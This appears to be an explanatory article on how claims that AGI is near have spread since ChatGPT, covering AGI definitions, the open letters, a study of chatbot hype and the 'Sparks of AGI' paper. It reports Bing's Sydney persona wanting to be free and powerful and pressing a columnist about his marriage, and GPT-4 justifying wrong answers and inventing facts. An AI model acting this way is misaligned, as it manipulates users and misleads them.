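# Claims that AGI is near since ChatGPT, and how research announcements spread them

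## What AGI and hype mean, and how AI results are announced

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. For most of its history, AI was narrow, meaning that each program did one kind of task, such as playing chess, translating or recommending treatments for infections. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, company leaders, researchers and journalists have repeatedly said that AGI is close, and some have said that it is already here.

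In September 2026 the science journalist Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term “AGI” has steered trillions of dollars in investment. He also observed that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. A claim that AGI is near therefore has no definite meaning unless one knows which definition the speaker is using.

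### Where the term came from

The founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines in the 1950s, before the term AGI existed. In 1960 one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade. When that did not happen, the field adopted more modest goals, and researchers turned to special-purpose systems that worked. By 1977, a standard textbook gave the aims of AI as making computers more useful and understanding the principles of intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM.

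A few kept to the old aim, which did some harm to their reputations. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about real thinking machines was considered a "nutcase". Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject under the working title "Real AI", which he thought was too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for a better title. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the obvious alternative, "strong AI", made every existing system sound weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. Gubrud meant systems that could take the place of human intelligence in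 essentially any industrial or military operation.

Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, while Wang (2007) gives 2006 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Wang still updates. Wang dates the start of the research field to the book's publication. About 40 people attended a workshop in 2006, and the group started its own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because mainstream AI researchers did not share its outlook.

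These researchers never agreed on a definition, but many of them had learning in mind. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI should have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", though it need not actually solve every one. An entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) likewise requires that a system be able to acquire a very wide range of skills by itself. Many people now use the term for a level of performance instead, often a superhuman one. Musser explains that this is different from generality, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

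### Four positions on what counts

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also co-wrote the most abstract definition in circulation. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers experts' definitions of human intelligence and reduces them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a job. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but an intelligent player who notices that the coins are biased changes the guess.

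To get from single games to general intelligence, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum is high only for an agent that does well in very many environments. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. The measure also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure degrees of intelligence on an absolute scale, whereas an IQ score only ranks a person against a population.

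OpenAI needed a clearer endpoint, and its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter is a statement of principles that dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The definition ties AGI to the labour market, where some things can be measured. It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, whether manual work is included, or who decides. OpenAI has also used other wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while *Our principles*, by the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), uses the term twice without defining it.

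For Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, economic value is the wrong thing to measure: the iPhone earns billions and is not generally intelligent. Their AGI matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they test for it much as psychologists test people. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that rests on a century of test results, and give each 10% of the score:

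- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving old ones accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

On the scale proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored 0% for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that weighting the abilities equally is one choice among many and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

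In 2023, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already argued, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that large language models were AGI. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that a narrow system does only the tasks it was trained for, whereas a language model can attempt a new task from a description or a few examples. They grant that the models of the day invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but point out that ENIAC, the computer of 1945, was also slow and unreliable and was still the first general-purpose electronic computer. The psychologist Marcus (2023) rejected their claim a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He is also one of the many co-authors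 of the ten-ability definition.

Two people could agree on every fact about GPT-4 and still disagree about whether AGI arrived in 2023, because they define AGI differently. GPT-4 powered the paid version of ChatGPT that year, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that models of its kind had already achieved generality. On the ten-ability test, it earned 8 of 10 points for general knowledge and 6 for reading and writing, but none for unfamiliar reasoning, vision or hearing, so it fell far short of AGI. It also fails the Charter's definition, because OpenAI described it at its release as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. It would get a score on Legg and Hutter's scale, but that score wouldn't settle whether it is AGI.

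### What makes a claim hype

The most workable definition of hype is claims stronger than the evidence available when people make them, and the spread of those claims. By this definition, a claim can be hype even if it later proves true.

To judge a forecast fairly, readers need to ask separately whether evidence supported it when it was made and whether it comes true. They can look into the first question at once by asking what the speaker had measured, but they have to wait to answer the second. Suppose a man who knows nothing about racing announces that a certain horse will win, and it does. His listeners still had no reason to bet on it. Anyone who merges the two questions will credit lucky forecasters with knowledge they never had, and will treat a claim as refuted when critics have shown only that it lacked evidence.

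Skeptics can also claim more than their evidence supports. The historian in *Communications of the ACM* argued that language models are poorly suited to producing new ideas because they build text one word at a time. But in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who deny that AGI has arrived, counted correct solutions to open mathematical problems among the models' results.

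Some scholars make implausibility part of the definition of hype. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) coins "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation that are set so far in an undefined future that hardly anyone can check them now, and describes AGI as lacking "clear definition or technical feasibility". The point about dates is a good one, since no one can show that a promise without a deadline has failed. But if doubtful feasibility is part of the definition, calling AGI talk hype prejudges whether anyone can build AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves also grants that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs, which fits better with the narrower sense of the word.

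Warnings can be hype as well. The historian's column uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "critihype", meaning alarm that inflates a technology's importance, to describe a 2023 statement by machine learning experts about the risk of extinction. Companies may well gain attention from such a warning, which is a reason to examine the evidence for it closely but doesn't suggest that it is false.

### How results reach the public

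A research announcement is any first public statement of a result. What matters for the audience is who examined the work beforehand.

A reviewed paper gets the most scrutiny. A journal editor or conference committee sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who criticise the method, ask for changes and may reject it. This usually takes months. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiments, though, and often cannot when a company keeps its model private. Publication in a journal does not guarantee this kind of review. In 2026, for example, four academics at UC San Diego declared in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. Their article was an invited Comment, according to Johnson of the same university. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that such claims depend on redefining AGI.

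Much AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper put online before peer review. Preprint server moderators check that a submission is scholarly and on a suitable subject, but leave readers to judge whether it is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues released their definition of AGI this way, so GPT-5's score of 57% could spread before any referee had examined the weights used to calculate it.

Conference organisers invite speakers whose past work they respect, but nobody reviews the talks themselves, so a speaker can present a hunch with the same authority as a measured result.

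Companies mostly announce new models on their own websites. Their staff have usually tested the model at length and know more about it than anyone outside, but they also choose which tests to publish and which rivals to compare it with. At a press briefing, reporters can ask questions, but they have often agreed to hold the story until a set hour, which can leave little time to find an independent expert. Only the author has to check a social media post. A public statement without supporting evidence can mean little. In late September 2023, Altman announced that "AGI has been achieved internally", but he took it back a few hours later, and Marcus allows that he may have been joking.

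One result can appear first as a post, then as a preprint the same week, and as a reviewed paper a year later, long after the news coverage has ended. Where a result first appears matters less for computer-checked mathematical proofs, because anyone with the right software can verify them.

### The perceptron in 1958

Announcements of AI research went beyond the results long before ChatGPT. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network invented by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. A neural network is a set of simple units that loosely imitate nerve cells and change with experience.

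In a perceptron, light-sensitive points feed randomly chosen "association units", which push a response unit towards one of two answers, say 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. Every association unit that fires gains strength, and those on the side of the winning answer gain it faster. During training, the experimenter forces the right answer. After enough examples, the "square" side outweighs the other even when a square appears in a new position. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would name a familiar figure correctly with a probability of 0.92 and a new one with a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

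No such machine existed yet. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), the pilot model was about a year from completion and had been simulated on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. At the demonstration, the IBM machine learned to tell left from right in about fifty attempts. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Five days later, the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Another newspaper ran "Shades of Frankenstein!", according to Dartmouth's *A Forgotten Pioneer of AI, Recovered Through Poetry and Biography* (2026).

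The people behind the machine, and not only the reporters, used strong language about it. The Navy's newsletter article opens with the claim that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a system that identifies its surroundings "without any human training or control". Rosenblatt used the second phrase too, in his laboratory's magazine that summer, and told readers that they were about to witness the birth of such a machine. His scores for squares and circles cannot support that claim, because they came from a perceptron that an experimenter had trained. He reported in the same article that this version, left to itself, ended up giving the same answer to everything. A book description from Open Book Collective calls the perceptron innovative and impressive, and says its funders, the press and its inventor were all responsible for overselling it.

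Reporters saw the actual machine, the Mark I, on 23 June 1960, according to SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. Neural networks were popular at the time. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) recounts that researchers had almost abandoned them by the later 1960s, and they came back decades later. Rosenblatt had written in 1958 that perceptrons could learn to distinguish letters and human profiles and, with slight modifications, speech. Far larger networks with many layers now do all of this, and ChatGPT runs on one. His evidence in 1958 was a calculation and a simulation about simple shapes, and much of what he predicted from it came true some fifty years after he had led people to expect it.

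## ChatGPT's launch and the first claims that AGI was near

Unlike the perceptron, ChatGPT came with modest claims from its developers. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and announced it in a post on its website. OpenAI (2022) described it as a free "research preview" and said that it wanted users to help it learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. The post does not mention AGI.

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a language model that finished training in early 2022. It first trained the model to imitate sample conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Trainers then ranked several possible answers to the same message, and OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that scored answers. Over several rounds, it adjusted the chatbot to give answers that scored well. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect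 or nonsensical answers". It said this was hard to fix, partly because the scoring stage had no source of truth. The chatbot could also respond that it didn't know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose main sessions were scheduled in New Orleans from 29 November to 1 December (NeurIPS, 2022). OpenAI announced it online rather than at the conference. VentureBeat (2022) reported the same day that rumours about the next model, GPT-4, were already circulating at NeurIPS. Altman wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had many limitations and was "very much a research release".

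OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT. The company's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn and changed its mind only in November. OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance."

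Other people made the larger claims. On 3 December, three days after the launch, Tesla head Elon Musk wrote that ChatGPT was "scary good" and that "We are not far from dangerously strong AI". He gave no measurement to support this. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how chatbots became famous, quotes the post.

*ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported in February 2023 that ChatGPT had reached about 100 million monthly users in January. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. The figure was an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, based on web traffic data from the firm Similarweb, but many people, including Bareis, have since repeated it as a plain count. The growth was extraordinary even if the estimate was well off. It was evidence that people liked talking to a language model, but not that such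 models had suddenly become more capable, because the underlying model was most of a year old by then. Many users had never tried a language model before, so they probably saw several years of progress all at once.

### Bing and the race over search

Google's executives were alarmed within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In December 2022, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times account that the company was worried about its search engine. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, put the same technology into its search engine, Bing, and showed it to reporters on 7 February 2023. "A race starts today", its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the event (NPR, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he also wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google, which unveiled a chatbot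 called Bard that week.

The companies were competing over web search. Competition affects when AGI might arrive, since it brings in money and staff, but it doesn't show how far the companies still have to go. The rivalry has lasted. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* that Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI over Google's Gemini, three years after Google declared one over ChatGPT.

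A week after Microsoft's event, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking to the new Bing. The Irish Times also ran his column, as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023). Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that if it had one, it would want to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour, it called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him, and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, then started writing about love again.

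Roose told his readers that Sydney was not sentient, that language models guess which answers fit, and that his own questions might have made an unhinged answer fit. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, suggested that the length and range of the conversation had contributed to Sydney's answers. Even so, Roose wrote of "a foreboding feeling that AI had crossed a threshold".

The transcript is good evidence that Microsoft could not predict its product's behaviour. Scott called the episode part of the learning process and said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". The transcript is weak evidence about AGI, because writing like a lovesick character from science fiction does not show that a model has become better at planning, remembering or reasoning. But readers now had a reason to find the technology frightening, and people easily assume that a frightening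 machine is also capable.

### Altman's essay and the two open letters

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, Altman explained how ChatGPT fitted into the company's larger aim and how the company planned to prepare for AGI, which he defined as AI generally smarter than humans. OpenAI would release successively more powerful systems so that people and governments could adjust gradually. It might later submit to independent reviews and agree to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows.

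Altman gave no date for AGI. He wrote that it could come soon or in the far future, that progress "could hit a wall", and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, so it is a misreading to cite the essay as a forecast of imminent AGI. He did assume that progress would continue in that direction, writing of OpenAI's systems getting closer to AGI and of a later transition to superintelligence as perhaps the most important project in human history. He offered no measurement of how much closer ChatGPT had brought anyone to AGI.

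VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* said that most of ChatGPT's new users surely knew little about OpenAI's history with AGI and thought of the company as a maker of toys and work assistants. Its writer giggled at OpenAI's talk of human flourishing when its technology had just produced Sydney. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, which took the danger seriously, compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to behave well about the climate at some indefinite later point.

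*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter quoted Altman's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories agreed and said that point was "now".

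They also wrote that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". This claim goes further than anything in Altman's essay, and others could check it because it is about the present. In support, they cited the paper in which Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and OpenAI's own technical report on the model. People who wanted to restrain the companies were thus relying on the companies' descriptions of their product, which may have been accurate but were not independent.

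Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time it made the news at the end of March. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) from Mila, his research institute. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no company paused.

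The heads of the leading companies had not signed the March letter, but on 30 May they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives and researchers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

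The statement is one sentence long and mentions neither AGI nor a date, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2080 could have sincerely signed it. Hendrycks, the center's director, defended it as planning ahead. He said that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". Still, the public had now heard the heads of three companies compare their line of work to nuclear war. People could naturally have inferred that these companies were close to building something that dangerous, which their leaders may have believed but had not said.

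### Bareis's study of chatbot hype

Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, wanted to know who and what had set off this excitement. He examined three kinds of material, covering November 2022 to August 2024. He read the websites of six chatbots, using archived copies to see how the companies' descriptions had changed. He collected public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, including Altman, Musk, Nadella, Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also searched The New York Times for three terms and found 97 articles for "ChatGPT", 46 for "LLM" (large language model) and 723 for "chatbot". After removing duplicates and unrelated items, he concentrated on 86 articles. He interpreted the texts by marking metaphors, motifs and stories and working out how they fitted together.

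He found four building blocks. One is "strategic ignorance", in which companies presented a system that predicts words as if it were a store of knowledge. ChatGPT's and Meta's start pages, for example, carried the invitation "Ask me anything". Another is "the weird and eerie", the panic over uncanny behaviour, with Roose's evening with Bing as the main case. In "the battle", the press presented competition between large companies as a spectacle. The fourth, "crossing the line of the normal", is talk of apocalypse and of an almost religious mission, which he finds in the two open letters and in Altman's writing about superintelligence.

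Bareis's scheme fits the events of those six months well, and it explains how people who disagreed about almost everything could add to the same excitement. Some of his specific claims are weaker. He writes that the companies failed to make the limits of their chatbots clear, but OpenAI's post on the day of ChatGPT's launch listed wrong answers first among its limitations, and VentureBeat repeated the warning within hours. Far more people presumably saw the start page than the post, so his complaint is partly fair as a criticism of the product's design. He also argues that The New York Times used the language of battle more than the chief executives did, and quotes Google's Sundar Pichai, who disliked the word "race", but Nadella had used that word at the Bing launch.

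Bareis also overstates the sceptical case when he writes that a language model's output is "always fictional" because it comes from predictions. Predictions can be right, and GPT-4, a system of the same type, earned most of the points for general knowledge on the ten-ability test.

Bareis's choice of material also limits the study. He used one newspaper, which cannot represent the whole press even if other outlets follow its lead. He picked the 17 figures by tracing who refers to whom within an elite network, and he acknowledges that the selection is not exhaustive. It includes no prominent sceptic such as Marcus, so the study could show little about what sceptics contributed. He gives examples of each building block but does not count how many of the 86 articles contain it, so readers cannot tell whether alarming articles were typical. He also acknowledges that he lacks data on investment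 and share prices, which matters because his theory is partly about who profits.

The most serious problem is Bareis's definition of hype as a social dynamic around a promise that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". As with Belsunces Gonçalves's definition, anyone who calls a promise hype has already decided that it is implausible. The study shows in useful detail how chatbot makers and newspapers spread a story about the future, but it can't show that the story is false. Bareis also says that judging hypers' claims by evidence or plausibility misses the point, because hypers don't care about truth. That may be true of some of the 17, but it doesn't fit Bengio and Hinton well, since they had spent their careers on the technology and had come to fear it.

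### Who gains from talk of AGI

Bareis belongs to a wider group of critics who argue that AGI claims benefit the people who make them by attracting money, shaping policy, and drawing attention away from harm that AI is doing now.

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender link claims about AGI to money. They quote Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said in January 2025 that AGI was "coming very, very soon" while standing beside the US president at the announcement of Stargate, an enormous investment in AI infrastructure. They also cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Belsunces Gonçalves explains why a vague promise suits investors. It is hard for a product with one narrow use, such as insulin, to recover from a failure, but promoters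 of a general technology can always move to a new promise, and backers with quite different hopes can all invest in it.

This account of the incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the money came in because of AGI talk. Microsoft announced another multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch and a month before Altman's essay. By then OpenAI had been talking about AGI for years, but it also had a product that millions of people were using, which attracts investors too.

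The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, argues that AGI lends the technology a "veneer of inevitability". It says governments feel excused from acting on the systems already in use because if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. Hanna and Bender connect the same promises to the US House of Representatives' vote for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Politicians also used similar language. Bareis records that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's wording in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. In May 2025 she said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the next year, and scientists criticised her for it.

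The signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for audits, legal liability and ways of marking synthetic content. They even cited a paper on the dangers of language models that Bender had co-written. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that dealing with harm already under way was crucial. These texts make it harder to sustain Bareis's charge that the open letters pushed aside questions about misinformation and the power of a few companies. Perhaps reporters and politicians remembered only the warnings of extinction, but one would have to count the coverage to find out.

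Some critics extend the argument to the warnings themselves. In March 2023 the columnist Brian Merchant argued that talk of an AI apocalypse was good marketing for an executive like Altman, since it implies that the product is very powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) recalled his argument when the extinction statement came out. The article also quoted another writer, Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected that executives wanted regulation so that they could help write it.

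Marketing may well explain why some executives signed, but it does not explain everyone who did. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Bengio signed both letters as the head of an academic institute and had no chatbot to sell. Marketing is also an unlikely motive for the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

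A California bill also complicates the marketing theory. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, helped draft the bill. It would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. According to Bareis, large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The episode shows that the statement's organisers wanted regulation that the industry opposed. It doesn't rule out a marketing motive for the executives, since a company can enjoy the attention a warning brings and still fight the rules that would follow from it.

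The AI Now Institute argues that warnings have the same effect as boasts, whatever the speaker intends, because they make AI look all-powerful, draw in more users and feed the idea of an arms race with China. By this argument, even an honest resignation could raise a company's value. That is possible, and it would be a reason for people like Coxon to choose their words carefully, but it wouldn't be a reason to think they are mistaken.

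The motives behind claims that AGI is near, and the effects of those claims, can't show whether they are true, since people can profit from a true claim. Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender recommend their book *The AI Con* at the end of their article, but that is no reason to reject their argument. Critics can also overstate their case. The AI Now Institute writes that companies constantly claim AGI is "months or weeks away", but further down the same page it describes the industry's bold claim as "as little as two years". It also cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers could be wrong, but the survey is better evidence because it concerns the technology rather than anyone's motives.

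A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have only the speaker's word. Altman gave his readers no way to check how far ChatGPT had moved the world towards AGI, so it was reasonable for them to remember that he ran OpenAI. The signatories of the March letter based their claim about GPT-4 on a published paper, so anyone could read its tests and criticise them.

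## The 2023 paper that saw sparks of AGI in GPT-4

The signatories took their claim about GPT-4 partly from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page preprint that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research put online in March 2023. Bubeck and colleagues argued that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), by AGI they meant a system with broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level.

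### How Bubeck's team tested GPT-4

Microsoft's researchers began experimenting with GPT-4 in 2022, months before the public could. Their version handled only text, and OpenAI was still working on it. Bubeck said in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), from the same month as the paper, that he didn't know exactly what data OpenAI had used to train the model.

That was one reason he distrusted benchmarks, the fixed sets of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. If the answers were in a model's training data, it can score well without being able to work them out. Google had hidden an identifying code in a large benchmark, BIG-bench, so that developers could keep it out of their training data, but GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

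Bubeck also thought that tests designed for people assumed too much about the test-taker. GPT-4 passed mock job interviews for programmers, and on Amazon's it beat every human user of the practice website. But Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4, because interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not. Open-ended work, such as a film review, was also hard to score because it has no single right answer. His team therefore gave GPT-4 varied tasks that they hoped it had not seen before, and judged many of the answers themselves.

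One of these tasks was to draw a unicorn, which Bubeck chose because his three-year-old daughter loved them. He asked GPT-4 to draw it in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in mathematical papers. The result was abstract and imperfect, but it had a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, so he concluded that GPT-4 had grasped the concept of a unicorn. But TikZ drawings of other animals were easy to find online, so memorised drawings may have helped more than he thought. The team got better evidence from a follow-up test, in which they deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn. GPT-4 succeeded, and a memorised drawing would have helped less there because the new code had to fit the code that was left.

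Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4's answer was to arrange the eggs on the book in three rows and lay the laptop across them to make a flat surface for the next layer. This startled the researchers, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The plan is sensible, but one good answer can't show how often GPT-4 would fail on similar puzzles.

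The team asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Bubeck remembered thinking "What is going on?" when he read the answer. But the proof is more than two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks. GPT-4 could have taken the argument from its training data and supplied only the verse, which is still impressive, but more as writing than as mathematics.

### The weaknesses they found

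Bubeck's favourite example of a failure was also mathematical. He would give GPT-4 an equation such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and ask it to change one digit to get a different result, such as 591. A person can try one digit after another and find that changing the first 7 to an 8 works. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random. It wrote one word at a time and could not go back, so it continued from the wrong guess and justified it.

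GPT-4 also made things up. When the team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it answered gate C2 instead of B3. It made mistakes in simple addition, and it could not prove theorems that humans did not know how to prove. It started every session with no memory of earlier conversations or of anything a user had taught it. Bubeck said he would consider it AGI in the full sense if it had memory and could learn.

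By his own account, GPT-4 could not plan ahead or learn from experience, and the paper's definition of AGI includes both. The paper's central claim would have been false by that definition without the word "incomplete".

### From the preprint to the headlines

The researchers were sometimes less cautious. They wrote that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence". Marcus quoted the phrase the day after Microsoft released the paper, in a post that Communications of the ACM republished. Bubeck called his lecture at MIT "First Contact", the usual term for a first meeting with aliens. The lecture's abstract, on the page for MIT CSAIL's *Hot Topics in Computing*, promised a discussion of whether artificial intelligence "has arrived", with "intelligence" in capitals.

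Microsoft promoted the paper on Twitter, where both admirers and critics discussed it. In at least one early news report, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the writer cautioned readers to put the emphasis on "sparks" and quoted the researchers' description of GPT-4 as "only a first step".

The New York Times published its article two months later, on 16 May. The reporter quoted critics at length and explained that the researchers had used an early version of GPT-4. But the headline was about "signs of human reasoning", and the article defined AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, which is far more than the paper's definition requires.

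Shorter reports then combined the newspaper's definition of AGI with the researchers' claim. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's 'General Artificial Intelligence' Claims Spark Debate* reported that, according to the paper, Microsoft had a system that demonstrated AGI, meaning "a machine that can do anything the brain can do". Bubeck and colleagues had not claimed that GPT-4 could do this. HotHardware's headline, *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning*, named ChatGPT instead of GPT-4. The free version of ChatGPT ran on an older model, so readers who used it to check the claim would have been testing the wrong one. Axios left out the word "incomplete" but quoted the researchers as calling GPT-4 a significant step towards AGI, which implies that AGI had not arrived.

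### Objections and answers

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because OpenAI never released the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft's researchers had used. People could try the same tasks on the public version, but Microsoft described it as less powerful, so a failure there would not refute the paper. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's design nor its training data, so scientists had to take everything on faith.

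The main problem with the secrecy about training data was that it made it harder to tell whether GPT-4 had solved a problem or memorized the answer. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a test by Horace He on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from 2021 and found that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September of that year, regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

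Bubeck had hoped to avoid this problem by inventing new tasks, and the contest results do not show that GPT-4 had memorised those. But they are strong evidence against his claim in the podcast that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman at coding". That claim was hype, regardless of what later models could do. The early version of GPT-4 may have been better than the public one, but a superhuman programmer should be able to solve an easy new problem.

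Critics also objected to the choice of examples. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the researchers themselves called their approach subjective and informal. Even one hand-picked success can show that a model is able to do a task, but no number of them can show how reliably. Ece Kamar, also a researcher at Microsoft, acknowledged that GPT-4's behaviour was not always consistent.

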